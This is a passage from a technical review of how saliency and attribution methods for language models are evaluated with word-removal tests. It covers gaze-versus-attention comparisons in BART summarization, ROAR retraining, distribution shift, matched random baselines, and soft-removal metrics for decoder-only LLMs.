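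It is unclear how far these results apply to BART. Each sentence had 23 target tokens, whereas the average summary in SSG23 has 119. Voita and colleagues used a model trained on one million sentence pairs to compare the prefixes, and models trained on more data relied more on the source. Relevance propagation is also a saliency method, so the way it divides credit would also need a removal test.

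Even if BART relies on the human prefix, that alone doesn't explain why gaze did so much worse than attention in the per-step test. If the prefix makes the source less important, removing any source words should do less damage. Suppose that in free decoding, removing words by attention raises the loss by 1.0, by gaze 0.9, and at random 0.5. If forced decoding halved every effect, the increases would be 0.5, 0.45 and 0.25, and gaze would still be close to attention and well above random. In the actual test, removing words by attention did much more damage than random removal, so BART clearly used the source, but removing words by gaze often did less damage than random removal. The prefix can explain this only if it makes up for the gazed words in particular. It might, if writers often look back at a source word they have just used, because that word is then already in the prefix.

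Ikhwantri's other evidence is that fine-tuned BART beat pre-trained BART only in forced decoding. In free decoding, it had the lower average ROUGE-1 in every collection (0.299 against 0.450 in CS19). Exposure bias could explain this if fine-tuning had made it worse. But the length rule also puts the fine-tuned model at a disadvantage, because it had learned from XSum to write one-sentence summaries and had to produce well over a hundred words for a typical text. Forced decoding avoids this problem because the model continues from the human summary at every step. Copying also helps the pre-trained model in CS19, where the human summaries are 80% as long as their sources. The reversal therefore doesn't show how much either model relied on the prefix.

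### What else changed between the tests

| | Per-step removal | Whole-text removal |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding words | From the human summary | BART's own |
| Gaze ranking | One writer, while writing one word | All writers, over the whole writing phase |
| Attention ranking | For the current generation step | Pooled over all steps |
| Timing of removal | Afresh at every step | Once, before BART starts |
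| Length of the output | One prediction per human word | Within five tokens of the human summary |

Pooling the gaze data may matter most. In the per-step test on SSG23, about nine in ten of the 50 removed tokens had no fixations in the matching time slice. Pooling largely solves this problem, because the 53 sessions contain about 35,000 fixations on two texts with 928 tokens between them, or roughly 38 per token (somewhat fewer without the first reading). The pooled ranking is the first in these experiments that reliably separates words people looked at often from words they looked at rarely. For that reason alone, removing its top-ranked words could do more damage, whatever the decoding method.

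Pooling has the opposite effect on attention, because the tokens are no longer ranked separately for each word that BART is about to predict. The same 50 tokens are now used for the entire summary, though many of them matter at only a few steps. The gap between the two rankings may have closed partly because the attention ranking got worse.

The attention scores also come from a different summary than the one they are supposed to explain. Ikhwantri computed them while forcing BART to predict the human summaries, then used them to choose which words to remove before BART wrote its own. If the human summary mentions interest rates and BART's doesn't, the ranking can put "interest" near the top even though BART didn't need the word. If removing it then had little effect, that wouldn't be evidence against attention as an explanation of BART's summary. Using the human summaries may also raise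 the correlation between attention and gaze, since people write about the passages they look at.

### An experiment to separate the causes

An experimenter could test the effect of decoding by keeping everything else fixed, including the pooled rankings and whole-text removal, and running BART on each shortened source twice, once with the human summary as the prefix and once with the summary BART generated from the full source. At each step, the experimenter would find the token with the highest probability under BART given the full source and that prefix, then measure how much the loss for this token rises after the removal. This avoids ROUGE and makes the two prefixes comparable, because both measurements use BART's most probable token.

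Let $L(r, c)$ be the average rise in loss for ranking $r$ and prefix $c$. The quantity of interest is

$$I = \big[L(\text{attention}, \text{human}) - L(\text{gaze}, \text{human})\big] - \big[L(\text{attention}, \text{own}) - L(\text{gaze}, \text{own})\big]$$

Ikhwantri's account requires $I$ to be clearly positive, meaning that attention leads gaze by more when the prefix is human. If a human prefix weakened all effects equally, any lead of attention would shrink and $I$ would be negative. If $I$ is near zero, the decoding doesn't explain the difference between the two tests, although a fixed prefix still leaves out errors that build up in free decoding. A third run in which BART writes freely from the shortened source would include those errors.

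The other differences need their own comparisons:

- To test the pooling of gaze, the experimenter could rank words by the fixations of one writer, then five, then all, with the same decoding throughout.
- To test the timing, BART could write freely while the experimenter removes words by attention, once before the start or afresh at each step. Gaze can't be part of this comparison, because no person's gaze record corresponds to the words BART writes.
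- To test the origin of the saliency scores, the experimenter could compute them again for BART's own summary and see whether removal then does more damage.
- To test the length rule, fine-tuned BART could stop where it wants.

The experimenter could also measure directly how much BART relies on the prefix. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* describes a simple way to do this for translation.

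In this 2021 paper, the researchers repeatedly add random noise to the embeddings of the source words and record how much the probability of the next word varies. They do the same with the prefix and compare the two amounts of variation. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, by Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, instead traces each prediction to individual source and prefix tokens. Either method could show whether BART relies more on a human prefix than on its own, and whether it does so especially at the steps where removing the gazed words has little effect.

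## Does removal test the ranking or break the input?

BART learned to summarize from complete articles. An article with fifty masks is unlike anything in that training, so the summary may get worse because the input is unfamiliar, whichever words are missing. This mismatch, known as distribution shift, is the main objection to removal tests.

One can split the damage $D(r)$ from removing a set of words $r$ into a part $W(r)$ that comes from losing what the words said and a part $S(r)$ that comes from the unnatural input. The two parts can interact, so the sum is a simplification. For a random set $r_0$ of the same size, the comparison with the baseline is then

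$$D(r) - D(r_0) = \big[W(r) - W(r_0)\big] + \big[S(r) - S(r_0)\big]$$

A removal test measures only the left side. It supports the ranking if the last bracket is close to zero, which requires both removals to make the text about equally strange.

### Confident predictions from leftover words

Strange input can also keep a score high. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed the least important words first, unlike the usual test, for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. Their models answered questions about a paragraph, judged how one sentence relates to another, or answered questions about an image. They shortened only the question or the second sentence and left the paragraph, first sentence or image complete. They then gave people the full and the shortened versions.

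| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, full version | Human accuracy, leftover words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.27 | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| Sentence pairs, where the second follows from the first | 1.50 (all pairs) | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| Questions about an image | 2.30 | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The first row gives partial credit for overlapping answers. When one question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", was reduced to the single word "did", the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. By the sufficiency measure, "did" would be an excellent explanation, with a value of −0.13.

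Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. When they trained the models further to be uncertain about the shortened inputs, the average length of the shortened questions about a paragraph rose to 4.97 words, and accuracy on normal questions didn't fall.

But the result may reflect how the model actually works. The model still had the paragraph about Tesla, which mentions only one thing he did with the money. A model that picks a likely answer from the paragraph and largely ignores the question would behave this way. In another case, "Broncos" was the first word removed from "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", although the paragraph gives the practice grounds of two teams. Feng and colleagues regard that as a fault of the model, which the ranking had correctly exposed.

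They also found that the importance of words shifts as others are removed. In a question about a company that had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after just one other word was removed. A ranking computed on the full text may therefore no longer apply by the tenth removal.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy lost to removal comes from unfamiliar input, using a network that classifies photographs. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs with the same kind of damage, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed had survived, so the first network failed mainly because the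 input was unfamiliar.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They rank the pixels of every image in the training and test sets, replace a share of the highest-ranked ones, train a new network from scratch on the modified images and measure its accuracy. They trained five networks for each ranking and each share of pixels replaced. Under this test, plain gradients and integrated gradients identified important pixels no better than chance.

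They also compared the two procedures on artificial data with a known answer. Each example has 16 numbers,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

and the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ differ from zero, so only the first four numbers carry any information about the label. The terms $\eta$ and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ are noise. Hooker and colleagues took the worst ranking they could think of, with the twelve uninformative numbers at the top. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it didn't fall until the informative numbers began to go. They conclude that the test without retraining rewards a completely wrong ranking.

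The ranking is wrong about the data, but the first model really does use those twelve numbers. All 16 share the noise $\eta$, so the model can estimate the noise from the uninformative numbers and subtract it from the informative ones. The least-squares weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2 + 0.01}\,\mathbf{d}$$

which is in general non-zero in all 16 places. Removing the twelve numbers spoils the subtraction, and accuracy falls because the model depended on them. A retrained model learns to cancel the noise with the four informative numbers alone. Simple removal therefore gives the better answer about the original model, and ROAR the better answer about where the data hold information on the label. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, likewise treats ROAR as more of a guide to the key features of a dataset,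 because it measures a series of new models.

A retrained model can also switch to a substitute for a masked word. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If "great" is masked throughout the training data, the retrained classifier can rely on "liked", so its accuracy stays high even if the ranking was faithful. Their method, Recursive ROAR, addresses this by masking a tenth of the words, retraining the model, using it to rank the remaining words again, and repeating. They score each ranking by the area between its performance curve and that of a random ranking, as a percentage of the area for a ranking that immediately removed all useful information. On sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored 56.7 for RoBERTa and −13.9 for an older recurrent network. On one set of artificial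 reasoning questions, it scored −27.9 for RoBERTa and 25.9 for the recurrent network, though with very wide error margins. A method's success with one model or task therefore doesn't reliably predict its success with another.

Retraining also causes a problem that Madsen and colleagues call class leakage. Saliency scores for the correct label tend to mark "bad" as important in negative reviews, so the procedure masks it there and leaves it visible in positive ones. The new model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions a similar cue in images, the positions of the missing pixels. Such leaks make a ranking look less faithful than it is.

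The layout of the gaps can also change a result, independently of the ranking's merit. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before using them to remove pixels. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. A blurred map removes connected patches, which are harder to make up for than scattered pixels. When half of each bird photograph was removed, retrained networks reached 0.71 accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered at random and 0.28 if they formed one random rectangle. In Xu and Durrett's test on text, however, scattered gaps did more harm.

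ROAR isn't feasible for gaze because it requires a word ranking for every training text, and the three collections that Ikhwantri used contain gaze data for only eleven source texts.

### Training one model to expect gaps

A model can instead be trained on texts with words removed at random. This training requires no ranking, so the same model can be used to test any number of rankings. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trained BERT on two versions of every text, one complete and one with only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. Accuracy dropped by 0.7 points on average on complete texts and rose by up to 22.9 points on texts with words removed.

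Training with gaps also changed the removal scores. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues searched at random for the sets of words with the highest comprehensiveness. The scores averaged 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for those trained with gaps. Much of the higher score may be a reaction to strange input. Training with gaps may also have led the models to spread their reliance over more words, in which case each score could be accurate for the models it describes.

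Hase and colleagues nevertheless concede that, for one fixed model, simple removal leaves no doubt about what caused a fall in confidence, because the experimenter changed nothing except the words. A model that was familiar with gaps would be a different model. Someone who wants to know whether a particular version of BART depends on the words people look at therefore has good reason to test that version, and a large drop does show that its output depends on what is in those positions.

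They object that the size of the drop partly reflects things nobody wants to measure. They imagine a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask, so the word's importance is its probability minus the probability for a bare mask. The sentiment data contain no masks, so the probability for a bare mask depends on the random numbers used in training and on the network's initialization. Two classifiers could therefore agree on every real word and still give the same word different importance. This is a serious problem for the absolute size of a drop, but less serious when comparing two rankings on the same model with the same kind of gap, provided the gaps are laid out similarly.

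Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, went further than Hase and colleagues by masking anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each fine-tuning batch. RoBERTa maintained its accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets. When every word was masked, models fine-tuned with masks matched a rule that always picks the most common label, while ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse than that rule, even though RoBERTa's pre-training had included masks. In a statistical test on the networks' internal values, masked texts fell consistently within the familiar range only for the models fine-tuned with masks.

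On film reviews, occlusion then scored 171 on the same area measure, against 106 for integrated gradients. Scores can exceed 100 because these versions of the methods distinguish words that support the label from words that count against it. Removing only the supporting words can push the model to the wrong label, which is worse than leaving it with no information. When Madsen and colleagues ignored this distinction, occlusion led by only 55 to 45. Occlusion again has an advantage because it resembles the test.

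They suggest that the method would work for generated text with a score such as ROUGE. For the gaze studies, an experimenter could fine-tune BART once on news summaries with random masks in the articles, then use that model to test the attention, gaze and random rankings. The results would describe the new summarizer, though, and wouldn't show what the models in Ikhwantri's tests relied on.

### Ways of taking a word out

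Removal itself can mean several things. In the sentence "The Bank can hardly lower interest rates", taking out "hardly" has these effects:

| Method | Length and position | Grammar | Particular risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Text gets shorter and later words move up | Often breaks, but here stays intact | "The Bank can lower interest rates" reverses the meaning |
| Mask token | Unchanged | A visible gap | The model may never have learned to work around masks |
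| Padding that attention ignores | Unchanged | The neighbours "can" and "lower" remain, with a gap in the numbering | Real sentences have no such gaps |
| Zero vector in place of the embedding | Unchanged | A gap with no identity | No real word has this embedding |
| Another word, such as "soon" | Nearly unchanged | Intact | The new word adds information of its own |

Hase and colleagues compared five methods by removing the same random words with each and measuring the accuracy of ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models. Masking words or hiding them from attention reduced accuracy least. On film reviews, deleting words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best method did, and replacing them with a zero vector lowered it by up to 10.5 points more. Averaging over likely replacements from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse.

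They read lower accuracy as a sign of stranger input, which is doubtful for replacements. If a program replaces "superb" with "dull", the review still reads naturally but now contains evidence for the wrong answer.

A natural replacement can also put back what the experimenter meant to remove. After "prime", a language model will usually suggest "minister". Sarpong and Commey describe the underlying choice in terms of what it means for a feature to be absent. Let $x_K$ be the words that stay. One can fill the gaps with words $X'$ drawn without regard to the rest, or with words that fit it:

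$$v_{\text{free}}(K) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_K, X')\big] \qquad v_{\text{fitting}}(K) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_K = x_K\big]$$

The two versions agree only if the features are independent of one another, and words in a sentence never are. The first version measures dependence on the word but produces odd texts. The second keeps the text natural but measures only the information the word adds beyond its neighbours.

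The 2021 and 2024 summarization studies masked single tokens. BART's pre-training also used masks, but one mask often replaced several words, so an input with fifty masks for fifty separate words differs somewhat from its training data. Fine-tuning on XSum then used only complete articles, and Madsen and colleagues think models probably forget the mask token during such fine-tuning. They suspect that RoBERTa partly remembered it after training on a dataset of 7,542 examples, but XSum is much larger, with more than 200,000 articles. Masking is therefore more questionable for the fine-tuned summarizer than for the original BART.

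Models that only predict the next word may have had no masks in their training text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google, on film reviews. They counted an altered review as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original reviews. The table gives the share of unnatural texts after they changed the words that the gradient method ranked highest.

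| Change | Gemma fine-tuned on the task | Gemma trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Token for unknown words | 0.6% | 97.5% |
| Attention to the word set to zero | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Fluent replacement by another model | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The low figures for the fine-tuned version may be misleading, because training on labels may have made its probabilities for ordinary sentences too poor to separate normal text from damaged text. For the general-purpose version, masks are clearly among the worst options.

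Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore replace words in the test itself. A second model rewrites the top-ranked tenth of the words to change the first model's verdict, then the top fifth, and so on up to half. The better the ranking, the fewer words should have to change. For the fine-tuned Gemma on film reviews, the average share of words changed was 33.5% with the gradient method, 44.6% with random words and 45.7% with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients, which did best in Xu and Durrett's test, thus did slightly worse here than random words, although Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed it with only five steps and from a zero vector. They also report that the order of the saliency methods was consistent across rewriting models but differed markedly under the cruder kinds of removal.

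However, their test measures something slightly different from removal. Replacing a word in a review with "terrible" may change the model's prediction whether or not the original word contributed to it. With summaries, an experimenter could limit this problem by replacing a fact with another of the same kind. For example, if changing "inflation" to "unemployment" throughout the source sharply lowers BART's probability for "inflation" in the summary, BART was almost certainly taking the word from the source.

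### Building a fairer random baseline

The usual random baseline controls for the number of missing words and, if the experimenter uses the same kind of gap, for the general effect of masks or deletions. It doesn't control for the kind of word removed. Many words in English text are short function words such as "the" and "of", while people look longest at long and rare words. Removing such words may do more damage than random removal simply because they are nouns, whether or not anyone looked at them. Layout can have the opposite effect, which may explain why random removal often hurt BART more than gaze-based removal.

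A matched baseline replaces each removed word with a similar one that isn't on the list. For the summarization sources, it could work like this:

1. List the top-k words by gaze. For each word, note its word class, its length in letters and in BART tokens, how common it is in English, how often it occurs in the text, and where it stands.
2. For each word $i$, find words $j$ of the same class and number of tokens that aren't among the top-k, and choose among those with the smallest distance

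$$d(i,j) = \frac{|\ell_i - \ell_j|}{\sigma_\ell} + \frac{|\ln q_i - \ln q_j|}{\sigma_q} + \frac{|u_i - u_j|}{\sigma_u}$$

where $\ell$ is length in letters, $q$ frequency in English, $u$ position in the text, and each $\sigma$ the spread of that quantity across the text.

3. Draw some 200 sets of matches. Prefer sets with about as many neighbouring words as the original list, so that the gaps have a similar layout.
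4. Remove each set in the same way as the original words, and compute

$$\Delta(r) = D(r) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D(r_m)$$

where $r_m$ is the $m$-th matched set and $M$ the number of sets.

5. Do the same for the most salient words, with matches of their own.

In the news item on living costs, "inflation" might be matched with "government", another long and fairly common noun. If "inflation" occurs three times, its match should too, because masking one occurrence leaves two for BART to use. Words on both the gaze and saliency lists should form a separate group, so that the overlap doesn't raise $\Delta$ for both lists.

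The number of suitable words limits $k$. A CS19 source has 141 words on average, perhaps 70 of them content words. Removing 50 mostly long words would leave hardly any to match them with, so $k$ would have to stay at around ten or below. The longer IELTS33 texts allow a larger $k$.

Matching also changes what the comparison tests. The ordinary baseline tests whether BART needs the gazed words more than words in general. If people look at nouns and BART needs nouns, that counts as agreement. The matched baseline subtracts this effect to test whether gaze helps identify the words BART needs beyond what part of speech, length and position already show. Both results are worth reporting, but a gaze ranking that beat only the ordinary baseline would be much less interesting.

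### Testing the test on known answers

A removal test that finds no difference may be too insensitive to detect one. Checking this requires cases where the right answer is known beforehand. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) built 100 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only by one deliberate edit. In one condition, they deleted the only word that expressed sentiment, and in the other, they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence.

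Xie and Al-Moubayed scored internal features of GPT-2 Small instead of input words. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, had split the model's internal state into 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time. They first checked their outcome measure, which was how much higher GPT-2 rated "wonderful" than "awful" as the next word. It moved in the expected direction in 77% of pairs after a deletion and in 70% after an insertion. The measure therefore gave the wrong sign in roughly a quarter of cases, even though the cause was known.

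Xie and Al-Moubayed then checked whether the saliency methods could find the features that the edit had changed. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one (random guessing gives 0.5). SHAP, a method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the others, reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to notice. They warn against concluding that no feature matters when a removal has no effect.

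A simpler reason may contribute. If the method scores the sentence after the edit, the deleted word's features are mostly inactive and leave little to score. The method succeeded with insertions, but SHAP scores averaged over many other sentences did equally well. It may therefore have picked out features that usually go with sentiment, rather than those that mattered in the particular sentence.

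The same idea would suit summarization, with input words in place of internal features. An experimenter could add a single mention of an invented name to a source text, such as "Orla Venn" for the person who announced a plan. If forced decoding starts the summary with "The plan was announced by", BART can get the name only from that mention. If its probability for "Orla" is high at first, masking the name in the source should bring it close to zero, and a good saliency method should rank the name at the top for this step. Masking ten matched words in unrelated sentences should barely change the probability, since those words contain no information about the name. If the probability falls anyway, say from 0.9 to 0.5, the fall directly estimates $S(r)$, the damage caused by the masks themselves. Repeating this with deletion, padding and replacement words would show which way of removing a word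 disturbs BART least.

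## Removal tests for large language models

Large language models such as Llama and Mistral are decoder-only, whereas BART has a separate encoder and decoder. A decoder-only model processes the instruction, the source text and the output so far as one sequence, then predicts the next token. Per-step removal also works on these models, but they have to process the altered sequence from the start at every step. Programs usually save time by storing the internal vectors of earlier tokens, but they can't reuse the stored vectors for the output so far because these contain information from the removed words.

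In BART's encoder, every source word can influence the vector of every other, whereas a word in a decoder-only model influences only the positions after it. Masking the first source word in a decoder-only model can therefore change the vectors of all the later words, while masking the last source word doesn't change the vectors of the others. Random baselines for these models should match words by position. Otherwise, early words may look important merely because they come first.

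### Removing words with a probability

Zhao and Aletras proposed soft removal in 2023, and Zhao and Shan adapted it to text generation in 2024, in the paper on their saliency method ReAGent. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, set out how it works. Let $s_i$ be the saliency score of word $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To test sufficiency, a program keeps the word with probability $s_i$ and otherwise replaces its embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$ with zeros:

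$$\mathbf{x}'_i = e_i\,\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(s_i)$$

The comprehensiveness test instead keeps the word with probability $1 - s_i$. A word with a score of 0.8 therefore stays in about four of five draws in the first test and one of five in the comprehensiveness test. Huang and Chan average over 15 draws, and for longer outputs they repeat the test at every fifth generated token.

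The Hellinger distance measures how far the next-token probabilities move from $p_j$ to $p'_j$:

$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\Big[\sum_j \big(\sqrt{p_j} - \sqrt{p'_j}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no token in common. If two candidate words go from 90% and 10% to 50% each, the distance is about 0.32. With $H_0$ for the distance after zeroing the entire input, the two measures are

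$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0} \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{keep}}$ and $H_{\text{remove}}$ are the distances in the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests. High values are good for both.

Unlike a top-k test, soft removal depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so squaring all the scores would change its result but not Brandl and colleagues' curves. It is doubtful that soft removal produces more natural inputs than deleting a fixed set of words, because the model still receives zeroed embeddings, which did more harm than masks in Hase and colleagues' tests. Huang and Chan concede that the altered inputs may differ from natural text.

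### Equal removal budgets

Soft removal takes out more words when the average score is higher, which makes comparisons unfair. Suppose a source has 100 words. A writer looked at only ten of them, each with a gaze score of 0.5, so the average is 0.05. A saliency method gives 20 words a score of 0.8 and the other 80 a score of 0.3, so the average is 0.40. Soft-NC then removes about 5 words by gaze and 40 by saliency. Removal by saliency will probably do more damage, even if the saliency method chose less important words.

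Huang and Chan found this effect with Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. The sufficiency test kept 80 words on average with random scores and 18 with integrated gradients. The random scores got the better Soft-NS, 0.132 against 0.089.

Their correction, π-Soft-NC (and likewise π-Soft-NS), raises all scores of a ranking to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

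Here $m$ is the number of words. For a budget of 20 words in the example, $\pi$ is 0.20 and the saliency scores need $\alpha = 2$, since 20 × 0.64 + 80 × 0.09 = 20. The gaze scores can't reach this budget because zero raised to any positive power stays zero, so the test can never remove more than the ten fixated words. A fair comparison needs a budget below ten words, such as 5. At that budget, the gaze scores need no change, and the saliency scores need an $\alpha$ of about 6.25, which removes each of the 20 strongest words a quarter of the time and the others almost never.

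Giving a tiny score to every word nobody looked at would lift the limit, but the extra words removed would then be chosen at random from that group. Ikhwantri's per-step test had much the same problem with tied words.

This limit is serious because Huang and Chan found that saliency methods beat random scores only at large budgets, with $\pi$ above about 0.5. In SSG23, a writer looked at about 1% of the source words during one time slice, so a per-step comparison with gaze would have to use budgets at which the saliency methods may be no better than chance. Pooling gaze over many writers largely avoids the limit because the pooled gaze covers most of the text.

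Even with equal budgets, the differences between methods are small. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with a smoothed form of attention, had the highest average π-Soft-NC on both of their main models. On one model, it averaged 0.919 over five datasets, compared with 0.779 for random scores. Most of this lead comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, slightly less than plain attention at 0.57, and random scores average 0.50. On the other model, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.520 over all five datasets, compared with 0.499 for random scores and 0.490 for the plain gradient.

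### Stating what the scores explain

Removing the same number of words for two rankings doesn't make them comparable if they explain different things. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) asks researchers to specify the output they are explaining, the model score they use for it, the words that may receive credit, what stays fixed, and how the model generates its output. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words "Le chien est" help the model predict "noir" because an adjective is likely to follow, but they don't explain why the adjective means "black". To find that out, one has to hold the French words fixed and divide the credit among the English ones.

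Nguyen measured the difference with integrated gradients on OLMoE, a small open model, using 120 factual questions. When every token could receive credit, the model's own earlier output got 29%, the question got 25%, and the general instructions in the system prompt got 10%. Formatting markers got the other 36%, much of it going to the marker that opens the sequence. Holding the earlier output fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared a little over half of their top five tokens.

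A gaze ranking contains only words that people could see. If a saliency ranking also includes formatting markers, a top-k test may remove those first, and the output may collapse because the input no longer follows the conversation format. That would make the comparison with gaze meaningless, so the test should remove only source words under either ranking.

The model score also affects the ranking. Nguyen's rankings for a token's probability and for the logarithm of that probability correlated at only 0.47, although the two always rise and fall together. For the plain gradient the rankings would be identical, because

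$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$$

multiplies every word's score by the same number. Integrated gradients add up gradients along a path, and $p$ changes on the way. Points where the model is unsure count for little in the first ranking and fully in the second.

Some models require a further choice about what to hold fixed. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The selected experts can change along the path of integrated gradients, which makes the output jump in a way the gradient doesn't capture. As a result, the scores no longer add up to the total change in the output. With 200 steps, the median error was 47% of that change. It fell to 17% when Nguyen kept the experts fixed to those used for the real input. Scores that don't add up can still rank words usefully, since on the same model, removing words in the ranked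 order did more damage than removing them in random order for 91% of the output tokens.

### What to measure after removal

By Nguyen's rule, a removal test should change only the eligible words and then measure the same quantity that the ranking explains. Ikhwantri's whole-text test didn't do this, because the attention scores came from predicting human summaries, while ROUGE rated summaries that BART wrote afresh. An experimenter has three main options:

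| Quantity | What the experimenter does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the next token | Keeps the output so far and scores one token | Earlier output may give the token away |
| Probability of a fixed response | Scores every token of the original output | A few tokens can dominate the total |
| ROUGE of new text | Has the model write again and compares the result with a reference | Paraphrases lower the score, and chance matches raise it |

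The first two are closely related. For a response $y$ with $T$ tokens and a prompt $x$,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$. Scoring a fixed response therefore means scoring every next token while feeding the model its own original words.

The difference matters for models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both images and text. In one picture, an officer's cap is an important clue. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches when they counted only direct influence on the target, but second when they also counted influence through the model's written reasoning.

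They tested their method by keeping the response fixed and removing image and text tokens in order of rank. The average probability per response token fell faster when the ranking included indirect influence. The area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.187 with indirect influence and 0.273 without it.

A per-step test on the final answer could easily miss such a clue. Once the reasoning mentions the cap, removing it from the image may hardly affect the answer. Scoring the whole response reduces this problem, because removing the cap also lowers the probability of the reasoning tokens where the clue first mattered.

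### Content that survives removal

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) compares several quantities in one experiment. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of facts about a person, one per sentence, and had it write a biography. Each method then selected the facts that a given sentence of the biography came from. The researchers measured how much of that sentence remained when the model received only the selected facts, and how much remained when it received all the others. The table shows the first value minus the second, so higher is better.

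| How the facts were selected | New text implies the sentence | New text resembles the sentence | Probability of the original sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Rezaee and colleagues' method | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama's own explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

LIME removes many combinations of sentences and fits a linear model to the effects. Rezaee and colleagues' method trains a separate network to predict which facts matter, so it doesn't need to run Llama again after training.

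The ranking of the methods depends on which quantity is measured. Matching similar wording looks weak in the first column and by far the best in the last. It does well in the last column because it finds the facts that Llama had copied, and the exact words of a copied sentence become unlikely when its source is removed. The measure in the first column accepts any wording with the same meaning.

The random row is less informative than it looks because its scores are sparse, so the random baseline probably selects only a few facts. Keeping only two of fifteen facts preserves little, and removing two does little damage, so the difference is negative even though the facts were chosen at random. If the baseline selected half of the facts, the expected difference would be zero, because the remaining half would be just as random. Here too, each method should be compared with random selections of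 the same size.

When Llama didn't receive the facts with similar wording, its new biography still scored 0.542 for implying the original sentence, compared with 0.602 when it received only those facts. Rezaee and colleagues explain such high values by a model's ability to write plausible text from what it learned in training. The facts came from Wikipedia, so Llama may well have learned about some of these people in training. A removal test would then underestimate how much the model normally relies on the source, since the model can use what it remembers when the source is removed.

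The 0.542 score compares only the evidence that the text implies the sentence with the evidence that the text contradicts it, and ignores the possibility that it does neither. A biography that never mentions the fact could therefore score around 0.5, so 0.542 doesn't mean that half of the content survived. The remaining facts may also imply the missing one. The probability of the original sentence fell much further, to 0.197 on a scale where 0 is the value with an empty prompt and 1 is the value with the full list. An experimenter could separate memory from inference by giving the model only the person's name, or by using facts about invented people.

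### Two newer ways to score words

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid masks altogether. They average over every token $v$ that could stand in a given place of the prompt, weighted by how well it fits the rest:

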